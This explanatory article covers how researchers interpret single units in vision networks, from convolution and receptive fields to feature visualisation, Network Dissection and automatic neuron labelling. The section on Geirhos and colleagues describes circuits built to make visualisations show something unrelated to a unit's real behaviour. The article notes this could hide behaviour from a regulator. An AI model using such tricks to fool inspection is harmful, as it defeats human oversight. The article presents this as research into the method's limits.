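# What single units in vision networks represent: parts, textures, objects and the limits of reading concepts from them

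## What is a unit in a vision network, and what would it take for one to represent a concept?

A vision network is a program that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a result, most often a label such as "golden retriever". It computes the result in layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. Engineers design the layers, but training sets the weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. A training algorithm runs the network on labelled photographs, often from ImageNet, a collection whose usual version has 1,000 classes. The algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the final labels are correct more often, but nobody specifies what the layers in between should respond to.

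Researchers call the elements of a vision network's layers units, or neurons. In trained networks they found many units that respond to things people can describe, such as edges in the early layers, then textures, then wheels, heads and whole animals. Some concluded that a network develops human concepts and keeps each one in its own unit. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, traces this belief through the field. He argues that networks probably learn some human concepts, but he rejects the claim that single units hold them because the evidence is weak. Whether he is right depends partly on what networks do and partly on what "represent" means, two questions that are easy to confuse.

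### From pixels to class scores

Most work on single units concerns convolutional networks. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the basic operation: a small grid of weights, the filter, slides across the image, and at each location the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Take a 3×3 filter and an image six pixels square, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right:

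```
filter        each image row         each output row
-1  0  1      0  0  0  1  1  1       0  3  3  0
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

Over the three leftmost columns everything is dark and the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter's right-hand column lies on bright pixels and the sum is 3, and the next step also gives 3. At the last step all nine pixels are bright, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum returns to 0. A horizontal edge gives 0 everywhere, and a vertical edge with the bright side on the left gives −3. Most networks then apply a nonlinearity, a simple function applied to each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so of these edges the filter responds only to the vertical one with its bright side on the right.

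Because the same nine weights apply at every location, the output is a map of where that edge occurs in the image. This map is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels. Each filter in the next layer spans all of them, so a 3×3 filter with 64 incoming channels has 576 weights. This lets a later channel combine features such as a curve and a colour. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in a channel, while most work on interpreting neurons uses it for the whole channel. In the second usage, a unit is a channel. To get one number per image, researchers often average the channel over all positions.

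The region of the image that can affect an activation is its receptive field. In a first layer of 3×3 filters it is three pixels wide. A second such layer widens it to five pixels and a third to seven. Growth is much faster where a filter moves more than one pixel at a time, or where a pooling step keeps only the largest or the average value in each small window. For a single chain of L layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width

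r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1), summed over layers l = 1 to L,

where k_l is the width of the filter in layer l and s_l is its stride, the distance it moves at each step. Three 3×3 layers with a stride of two reach 15 pixels instead of seven. At the end of the convolutional layers the field is 195 pixels wide in a version of AlexNet, 483 in the 50-layer ResNet and 1,311 in Inception v3. The last two figures exceed the width of the image itself, which is usually 224 or 299 pixels.

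These widths overstate how much of the image drives a unit. When two filters of width three are stacked, the central pixel of the field connects to the output by three routes and each outermost pixel by only one, so with equal weights the central pixel has more influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that in simplified networks, influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. The width of that curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Training widens the effective field, but a late unit whose nominal field covers the whole photograph may still depend mostly on a patch of it.

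Many networks finish by averaging each channel of the last convolutional layer, then computing a score for each class as a weighted sum of those averages. The class with the highest score becomes the label. If a unit in that layer has a large positive weight for "bicycle", its activity raises the bicycle score.

### Vision transformers, and units versus directions

Vision transformers, now the common design for large vision models, make it less obvious what to call a unit. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, worked mainly with one called ViT-B16. It cuts the image into patches 16 pixels square and represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers, which twelve blocks revise in turn. Each block has an attention step, which combines information across patches, and a feed-forward step, which processes each patch separately. The feed-forward step expands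 the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity to each, and compresses the result back to 768.

In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) try three candidates for the unit: the 768 numbers that pass from block to block, the 3,072 numbers inside the feed-forward step, and the entries of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active entries in a large dictionary. The 768 numbers are a weak candidate because an engineer could rotate their coordinate system and adjust the surrounding weights to match, and the network would compute exactly what it did before, even though each number would mean something different. The feed-forward numbers can't be rotated this way because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, as it does on each convolutional channel. Researchers often give this as the reason any units are interpretable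 at all.

Ghiasi and colleagues chose the feed-forward step after trying both it and the attention step. When they synthesised images to maximise the attention step's internal numbers, they got noise-like patterns that were hard to interpret, while feed-forward units gave recognisable gravel and shopping carts. They suspect that the attention step's 768 numbers are too few to represent every feature separately. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) also takes its neurons from the feed-forward step, and these units are now the nearest equivalent of a channel.

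Attention gives even a first-block unit a receptive field as large as the image, but in practice units respond locally through most of the network's depth. On a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, a unit in the fifth block responded at the gravel patches and not at the lizard. The network computes its class scores from the class token, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no patch. When Ghiasi and colleagues cut the class token off from the patches until the last block, the network still classified 78.6 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent normally, so most of the pooling across the image happens in the last block.

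Each of the sparse autoencoder's entries draws on many units at once. A layer with N units assigns every image N activations, which locate the image as a point in a space with N axes. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, treat a unit as one of those axes and a direction as any weighted combination of them. If two units output 4 and 2, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. A unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions are part of how the network computes, since every unit in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of this kind. Directions also offer a way around polysemantic units, which respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated.

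### Textures, parts and objects

Network Dissection, a method from Bau and colleagues, labels units by comparing them with regions that people have marked in photographs. Bau and colleagues sorted the labels into colours, textures, materials, scenes, parts and objects. A texture is a repeating surface pattern with no outline of its own, such as stripes or gravel, so a piece cut from the middle is still the same texture. A part is a bounded piece of something larger, such as a wheel or a dog's head, and half of it no longer counts as that part. An object is the whole thing, such as a car or a dog.

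The borders between parts, textures and objects depend on who does the labelling. Feucht and Bau say that "object detectors" respond to planes, heads and fur, although a head is a part and fur is closer to a texture. Their examples of "parts" units in an image-generating network include units for the tops of chairs and the bottoms of windows, which have no everyday names in English. The number of units counted as matching parts or objects therefore also depends on the list of labels.

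The word "concept" also has narrower and wider meanings. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines a concept as any distinct, reusable piece of information, whether or not people have a description for it. Wheels, fur and dogs fit both definitions, but a texture that separates pandas from gibbons and that no one has noticed fits only the wider one.

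### Grandmother cells

Asking what a single unit responds to is a habit from neuroscience. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from individual cells in the part of a cat's cortex that first receives visual signals, and found cells that responded to lines at particular angles. This and later work suggested a hierarchy in which cells at each stage combine simpler features from the stage before. That idea inspired the first convolutional networks. Researchers later found cells in higher visual areas that were selective for curvature, texture, object parts and faces.

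If the hierarchy continued far enough, it would lead to a single cell that represents one's grandmother. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin invented the "grandmother cell" as a joke for his students. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) dates the joke to 1969, while *Genealogy of the "grandmother cell"* (Gross, 2002) dates it to 1967. The Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea under the name "gnostic units". In the rival view, the brain represents a complex thing by a pattern of firing across many cells. Hubel and Wiesel themselves doubted that a grandmother cell existed, but admitted that they had no good alternative.

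In 2005, recordings from human patients seemed to revive the idea of grandmother cells, because some cells fired for one actress across very different pictures. But *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the best known of these, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", did not fire when Aniston stood beside Brad Pitt, and did fire for her co-star Lisa Kudrow. In *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013), Roy, who believes in grandmother cells, lists Quian Quiroga, the lead author of the 2005 study, among the idea's opponents. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) objects that there are no reported cases of a patient losing recognition of one highly familiar object and nothing else, which suggests that recognition does not depend on such cells, even if they fire selectively.

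Barwich thinks the debate over grandmother cells was never settled because the term was never defined precisely. It was unclear whether such a cell represented a particular grandmother or grandmothers in general, and whether her voice or her perfume should activate it. Claims about what units in vision networks represent can easily be imprecise in the same way.

### Four things "this unit represents wheels" can mean

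One meaning of "represent" is *selectivity*, where a unit fires mostly for one concept, such as wheels. To test this, a researcher runs many images through the network, collects those that activate the unit strongly, and counts how many contain a wheel. The result depends on the images, because a unit that seems selective for wheels in street scenes may also respond strongly to clocks and sliced oranges. Conversely, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in monkeys, points out that cells that appeared uninterpretable can show clear selectivity when the images are more varied.

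Another criterion is *prediction*, which means that one can tell whether a wheel is present from the unit's activation. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, here reading only one unit. Prediction is stricter than selectivity in one way, since the unit must also respond to the wheels that a merely selective unit would miss. It is looser in another, since a probe could guess wheels fairly well from a unit that responds to road surface, because wheels tend to be on roads.

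The claim can also be that the network *uses* the unit to process wheels. Observation alone can't establish this, so the researcher has to intervene, for instance by switching the unit off (ablation) and checking whether the network performs worse on things with wheels. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish information that a probe can read out of a network from information that the network's behaviour depends on.

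Finally, there is *naming*, meaning that a person who looks at the unit's responses would say "wheel". Klindt and colleagues describe a related experiment in which participants see nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it weakly, then choose which of two new images also excites it. This tests whether people have grasped the pattern. They can succeed without having a word for it, whereas naming requires one. Freiesleben warns that people tend to find the concepts they already have.

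Published definitions combine different criteria. Freiesleben requires that the unit be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and that removing or altering the unit change how the network uses the concept in its predictions. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Neither definition includes naming as a criterion.

A hypothetical unit shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 photographs, 500 of which show a wheel, and a unit that responds to only 100 of the photographs. Ninety of those 100 contain wheels, compared with 5 per cent of the whole collection, so the unit is highly selective. It responds most strongly to bicycles and old carts, and anyone who looks at those photographs says "wheel".

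The unit is a poor predictor of wheels. It doesn't fire for 410 of the 500 photographs with wheels, because most of those show car wheels with solid hubcaps or wheels at an angle. Guessing "wheel" only when the unit fires gives the right answer for 9,580 photographs, compared with 9,500 for always guessing "no wheel". On an even mix of photographs with and without wheels, using the unit would raise accuracy from 50 per cent to about 59. "Wheel" is a reasonable but wrong name for the unit, which responds to spokes. The ten photographs without wheels that make it fire show umbrellas from below and halved oranges.

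The researcher then switches the unit off, and the network labels bicycles, carts and cars as accurately as before. The unit fails the test of use, but this result doesn't show why. Its outgoing weights may be tiny, or other units may respond to the same spokes and compensate for its absence. If the unit instead had a large weight for "bicycle" and no other units could compensate, switching it off would have made the network mislabel many bicycles, even though the unit missed 410 of the 500 wheels.

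## How do researchers find out what a unit responds to?

In the wheel example, the researcher already knew which photographs made the unit fire and why, but with a real unit, the researcher starts with only the weights. Beyond the first layer, these are hard to interpret because they multiply the outputs of other units rather than pixels. So researchers feed the network images, record the unit's activation and look for a pattern. Most of their methods use only the images that produce extreme activations, and this choice causes many of the methods' failures.

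### Photographs that excite a unit most

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, rank them by the unit's activation and look at the top few. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) did this with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and a network with five convolutional layers, and displayed the nine patches that activated each channel most. Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Some third-layer channels responded to textures such as mesh, some fourth-layer channels to dog faces and birds' legs, and some fifth-layer channels to whole objects such as keyboards.

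For one fifth-layer channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common. To find out which pixels mattered, Zeiler and Fergus worked backwards from the activation to the image. They set every other activation in the layer to zero, then reversed the layers one at a time. To reverse a layer, they put each pooled value back at the position it had come from, replaced negative numbers with zero and applied the layer's filters in reverse. This produces an image in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. For this channel, the structure that stood out was the grass behind the various foreground objects.

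They checked these projections by occlusion. They slid a grey square across a photograph and at each position recorded the total activity of one channel and the probability the network gave to the correct class. The channel's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that the projection had picked out. The class probability fell when the square covered the object, which is evidence that the network was not relying only on the surroundings. Because occlusion changes the image, it can show that a region matters, which ranking photographs can't. But it doesn't show which properties of the region matter, since the square removes shape, texture and colour together.

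Nine patches also show only what activates a unit most strongly. The unit might respond at 70 per cent of its maximum to something quite different, which would never appear among the nine. Sampling photographs from the whole range of activations solves this, but requires looking at many more of them. A harder problem is that things occur together in photographs. If the birds in a collection are always sitting on branches, the top nine can't show whether a unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

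### Synthesising an image

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, doesn't depend on which photographs happen to exist. An algorithm constructs an image that drives the unit as high as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, state the goal as finding the image

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ],

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. "Argmax" means the x for which the bracket is largest.

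The algorithm finds x* by gradient ascent. It calculates how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. We can leave out R and apply this to the 3×3 edge filter from the previous section, which has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. If the patch starts grey, with every pixel at 0.5, the activation is 0. Each pixel's effect on the activation is its weight, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the left column to 0.4 and raises the right column to 0.6. The activation becomes 3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.6. After five steps the two columns reach 0 and 1, the limits for a pixel, and the activation is 3. The patch now shows a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right, with a grey strip in the middle where the weights are zero.

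The effect of a pixel on a unit many layers up depends on all the other pixels, so the algorithm, which usually starts from random noise, recalculates that effect at every step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed the version that most later studies test. They usually maximised a channel's activity over the whole image. To visualise a class, they preferred to maximise its score rather than the probability the network computes from the scores, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

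Without the penalty R, this procedure mostly fails. It produces an image full of fine, noisy patterns that excite the unit strongly but look like nothing. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why. They think part of the cause is that pooling and filters that skip pixels leave a checkerboard pattern in the calculated pixel effects. They group the remedies, which researchers call regularisation, into three families:

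- *Frequency penalties* discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They also suppress real edges.
- *Transformation robustness* means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
- *Learned priors* restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. The results look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the second network.

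Stronger regularisation makes a synthesised image easier to recognise but brings back the problem that synthesis was meant to avoid. In the extreme case, the search is limited to real photographs, so things that tend to occur together in photographs also occur together in the result. No level of regularisation is neutral, so a feature visualisation always partly reflects its designer's idea of what images should look like.

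The method also works better in some layers than in others. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows images for the units of InceptionV1, a closely studied image classifier from 2014. The images from the middle layers contain recognisable parts, such as wheels and snouts. The appendix describes those from the last group of convolutional layers as "mostly nonsensical collages", which a reader can interpret only with the help of photographs.

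### Units with several facets

The collages arise partly because a unit may respond to several kinds of image. For example, the output unit for "grocery store" must respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront. Nguyen and colleagues call such units multifaceted. A single run of gradient ascent tends to mix the facets, putting fragments of each in different parts of the picture.

They solved this by changing the starting image. For each class, they recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each of roughly 1,300 training photographs. They compressed the activations to two dimensions, so that similar photographs lay close together, and divided the photographs into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started gradient ascent from that blurry average. For "bell pepper", this produced separate images of a single red pepper, yellow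 peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", it produced images of the seats inside and of the building outside by day and by night.

They did the same for units inside the network, using the 1,000 photographs or patches that excited each unit most. Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed more and more, first in rotation and colour and later in the number and kind of objects. However, the researchers set the number of clusters in advance, so the method can't show how many facets a unit has.

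Olah and colleagues use a simpler approach. They synthesise several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For example, the ordinary visualisation of one InceptionV1 unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit was probably responding mostly to fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. But the added term can also introduce unrelated details, and Olah and colleagues give eyes as one example.

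### Which images help people predict a unit?

A visualisation may look convincing and still teach people nothing about the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using a choice task similar to the one Klindt and colleagues describe. People saw nine strongly and nine weakly exciting reference images, which were either photographs or feature visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues. They then chose between two new images, which were always photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range.

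Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with feature visualisations, where guessing would give 50. They scored 92 per cent with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had meant only as a baseline, and were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 91 per cent with photographs and 72 with visualisations. When the only reference was one exciting image, the scores were 73 per cent with photographs and 64 with visualisations. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that looked especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

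One could object that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were also photographs drawn from the extremes of the unit's activation. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural images.

But Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be as easy as possible, using test photographs from opposite ends of the range, so neither score shows how well people could predict responses in the middle.

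### Networks built to fool visualisation

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a unit's visualisation could be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They built such a unit in InceptionV1 by wiring a few extra units into the network. Call the existing output unit for feathers F and the one for donuts D. They added a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The task is easy because feature visualisation starts from noise and never looks like a photograph along the way. The rest of the circuit amounts to

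B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C,

where k is a very large number, say 1,000. Suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 15 and D = 2. Then E = 1, so B = ReLU(2 − 1,000) = 0, C = 15 and A = 15. On photographs, A is a feather unit. During feature visualisation E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues added a copy of the circuit to every unit in the last layer and gave each unit the visualisation of a different class. In another version, they made the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The classifier was right 99.49 per cent of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

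Geirhos and colleagues' second method for manipulating feature visualisations doesn't need a classifier. It relies on the fact that synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does. They added units with a threshold so high that photographs never activate them, but feature visualisation does. The added units then determine what the visualisation looks like. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the visualisations of all 512 units were nearly identical, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

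These networks prove that a visualisation doesn't determine what a unit does with photographs, so a company could in principle hide a unit's behaviour from a regulator who relied on visualisations. They don't prove that ordinary training produces units with misleading visualisations. To investigate that, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes a synthetic cat image differently from a photograph of a cat in most of its layers, even though both activate the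 cat unit.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a researcher knows only which images produce the 0 and the 10. If the researcher guesses 5 for any other image, the error is at most 5. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because very different units can share the same two extreme images. The theorem covers only the worst case, and Borowski's participants did much better than chance with real units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

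### What lowers a unit's activation

Knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is part of knowing what it detects. A unit that fires for both bananas and duck bills doesn't detect bananas specifically, and a network may need negative weights to keep the two apart. An obvious way to study this is to collect the images that produce the unit's lowest activations. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, found that this works in InceptionV1's first layer, where these images look like colour-reversed versions of the ones that excite the unit most. In late layers the two sets seem unrelated, and people in their experiment couldn't learn to predict one from the other.

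They give ReLU as a reason to doubt that the images with the lowest activations mean much. The edge filter gives −3 for an edge with its bright side on the left and 0 for a blank wall, but ReLU turns both into 0. Later layers therefore receive the same value for both, and training doesn't favor a large negative value. Inhibition matters only when something else in the image would otherwise make the unit fire.

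Hamblin and colleagues look for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. To estimate how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes, they multiply its activation by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on the later unit. They then add up the positive and negative contributions separately. If an image gives +9 and −10, the total is −1 and the unit stays inactive. A blank wall might give 0 and 0 and also leave the unit inactive, but only the first image shows what the negative weights do.

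For an InceptionV1 unit that detects curves of one orientation, some tense images contained a matching curve in one place and an opposing curve in another. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, which is harder to interpret. If a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, unrelated features could also excite a unit by accident, and negative weights could cancel the effect. An image may therefore look tense for reasons unrelated to what the unit detects.

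### Automatic descriptions

A large network has too many units for people to inspect one by one. Network Dissection automates the labelling, but it can use only the labels on its list, and people must mark more photographs by hand to add a new one. Later methods describe units in ordinary language.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN. They took 20,000 units from seven networks and, for each, showed three people the 15 images that excited it most, with the active regions highlighted. The people described what the regions had in common. Hernandez and colleagues used these 60,000 descriptions to train one model that estimates how likely a person is to give description d for a set of regions E, and another that estimates how likely d is for any unit at all. MILAN chooses the description with the highest value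 of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d).

The second term penalises descriptions that would suit almost any unit. Suppose "colours" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "splashes of water" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "colours" scores −1.70 and "splashes of water" scores −1.14. MILAN therefore selects "splashes of water", the more specific description, although it is slightly less likely for these regions.

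On networks left out of training, MILAN's descriptions were closer to people's than Network Dissection's labels were. Its mistakes included calling brass instruments noodle dishes and describing a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no human descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, to score how well each photograph in a collection fits each of the 20,000 most common English words. The method then records the unit's activation for every photograph, averaged over the image, and picks the word whose scores best match the pattern of activations, giving most weight to the photographs that strongly activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of a network that classifies scenes, where the correct label for each unit is the name of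 its class. With the same list of labels, CLIP-Dissect named 58 per cent of the units correctly and Network Dissection 44 per cent. They also judged its descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and rated 65.5 per cent a good match.

All these methods start from photographs, so they have trouble separating things that occur together. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid photographs. They use vision-language models, in which a vision network called the encoder passes its output to a language model. They give the encoder a blank white image, add one direction to its activity at every position in a middle layer, and ask the language model to describe what it "sees". The directions come from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries, so the method has only described directions so far, not single units.

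Ferrando and colleagues compared descriptions of directions based on top images with descriptions produced by steering. For one direction, the top images gave a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. They examined the 300 directions where the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. In Gemma 3, a model from Google, the method based on top images wrongly described 125 background features as animals when a heatmap marked the active regions, while steering made no such errors. Blacking out the inactive regions instead cut the number to 23, so much of the error came from how the images were presented.

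However, steering alone was usually less accurate. Ferrando and colleagues generated images from each description and measured how often these activated the direction more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, the figure was 68 per cent with steering alone, 79 per cent with top images and heatmaps, and 84 per cent when they steered the encoder while showing it the top images. Steering also differs slightly from the other methods because it shows what the direction makes the language model report, not which images activate the direction.

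### Testing the descriptions

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that compares labelling methods by generating images from their descriptions of a unit. The main score is the probability that a generated image excites the unit more than an ordinary photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. For output units, the correct class name scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random names slightly below 0.5. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. The test may be somewhat unfair to MILAN, which often gave descriptions that are hard to turn into images, such as "white areas". All the methods generally scored worse on units in early layers.

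A description can score high on this test and still be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why with an imaginary unit that fires for pets. The six test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires for the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of firing images that fit | Share of fitting images that fire | Overlap (IoU) |
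|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual human check is to ask people whether a description fits the unit's top images. This measures only the first column and doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal". Generating images from a description has the opposite weakness. Pictures of dogs would all excite the unit, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". The last column, intersection over union, is the number of images that both fit the description and excite the unit, divided by the number that do either. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on this measure.

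Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for 18 scoring methods. One test randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels to make it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU and two others that also penalise both kinds of error. Neither of the scores Kopf and colleagues used passed. The 2026 steering results have a similar weakness. They rely on generated images and on the top images for each direction, so a description that is too narrow could still do well.

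Checking descriptions against photographs from a unit's whole range is more reliable but needs far more human labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cuts the number of labels about 30-fold by choosing more efficiently which photographs to show people. This and other savings reduced the estimated cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720. Of the five labelling methods the paper compared on vision units, Linear Explanations clearly performed best. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of giving it a single name.

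## Which parts, textures and objects do units match, and how closely?

It is hard to predict what the middle layers of a network trained to name objects should contain. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth, but a network might do just as well with patches that have no names. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by studying a network trained to name scenes, such as bedrooms and streets. Scenes consist largely of things that have names, so people could easily tell if some units responded to beds or lamps, even though the training labels never mentioned either.

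### Object detectors in a network that only names scenes

Zhou and colleagues compared two copies of AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. One was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs to classify objects, and the other on 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection to classify scenes into 205 kinds.

They first checked whether the scene network relied on objects to recognise scenes. Starting with photographs in which people had outlined every object, they repeatedly deleted the outlined region whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The smallest version of a bedroom image that the network still recognised contained the bed in 87 per cent of cases, but the wall in only 28 per cent. For bookstores, 96 per cent of these minimal images contained a bookcase.

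To see what single units responded to, Zhou and colleagues collected the images that activated each unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a small square covered. The squares that changed the unit's activation showed which region it responded to. In the last pooling layer this region was on average 72 pixels wide, although the nominal receptive field is 195. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at the top 60 regions for each unit. They named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and classified the theme as a colour or simple element, texture, surface, part, object or scene. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its theme. The researchers kept only units with a precision above 75 per cent, about 60 per cent of the units in each layer.

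The last pooling layer of the scene network has 256 units. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The six lamp units each preferred a different type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size of the figures or in what they were doing. The object network had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' legs and bodies. It had more part units than the scene network but fewer object units, even though only the object network had learned from object labels. (Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues later found part detectors in an object classifier too, including one for bicycle wheels.)

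Zhou and colleagues also asked why units detect some objects and not others. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in photographs of scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling a scene apart from others. Usefulness for the task therefore seems to matter more than frequency. 115 of the 256 units didn't detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may represent textures or parts, or that the network hadn't finished learning.

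The precision score covers only 60 of the 200,000 images in the collection. Like the human checks that Oikarinen and colleagues criticised, it leaves out images of lamps that do not activate a lamp unit.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with images that people had already labelled. They merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for textures and scenes apply to the whole image.

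The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline a concept. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation at every position. It then finds the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. Because a late layer's activation map is coarse (13 by 13 positions in AlexNet's fifth layer), the method enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T form the unit's active region, M. For each concept, the method compares M with L, the pixels that people labelled with that concept:

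IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant type, so a unit gets one score per concept for the whole collection. Suppose a concept covers 1,000 pixels, the unit's active region covers 400, and they share 200. The union is 1,000 + 400 − 200 = 1,200 pixels, and the IoU is 200 / 1,200, or 0.17. Half of the active region lies on the concept, but the score is low because the region misses 800 of the concept's pixels.

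The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. They summarise a layer by counting its "unique detectors", the different concepts that at least one unit matches. They report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Network Dissection also compared its labels with human judgements for an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters saw 15 highlighted patches for a unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's labels and 91 per cent of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. Some of the disagreements are about which aspect of a pattern to name. For example, people called one unit "windows", while the best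 match in Broden was the texture "chequered".

### What units match, by layer, network and task

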